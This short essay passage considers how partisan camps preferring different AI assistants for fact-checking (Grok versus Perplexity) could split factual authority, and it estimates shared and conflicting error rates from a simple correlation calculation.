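People also won't all choose the same assistant. Republicans already lean toward Grok and Democrats toward Perplexity when they want a post checked, which may divide authority between two assistants. If each assistant is wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both camps are wrong together on about 3% of claims, compared with 10% if everyone used the same assistant. But one camp is right and the other wrong on another 13.5%, so a person who stopped following the news because each side had its own facts would find the two sides' assistants contradicting each other on about one claim in seven.
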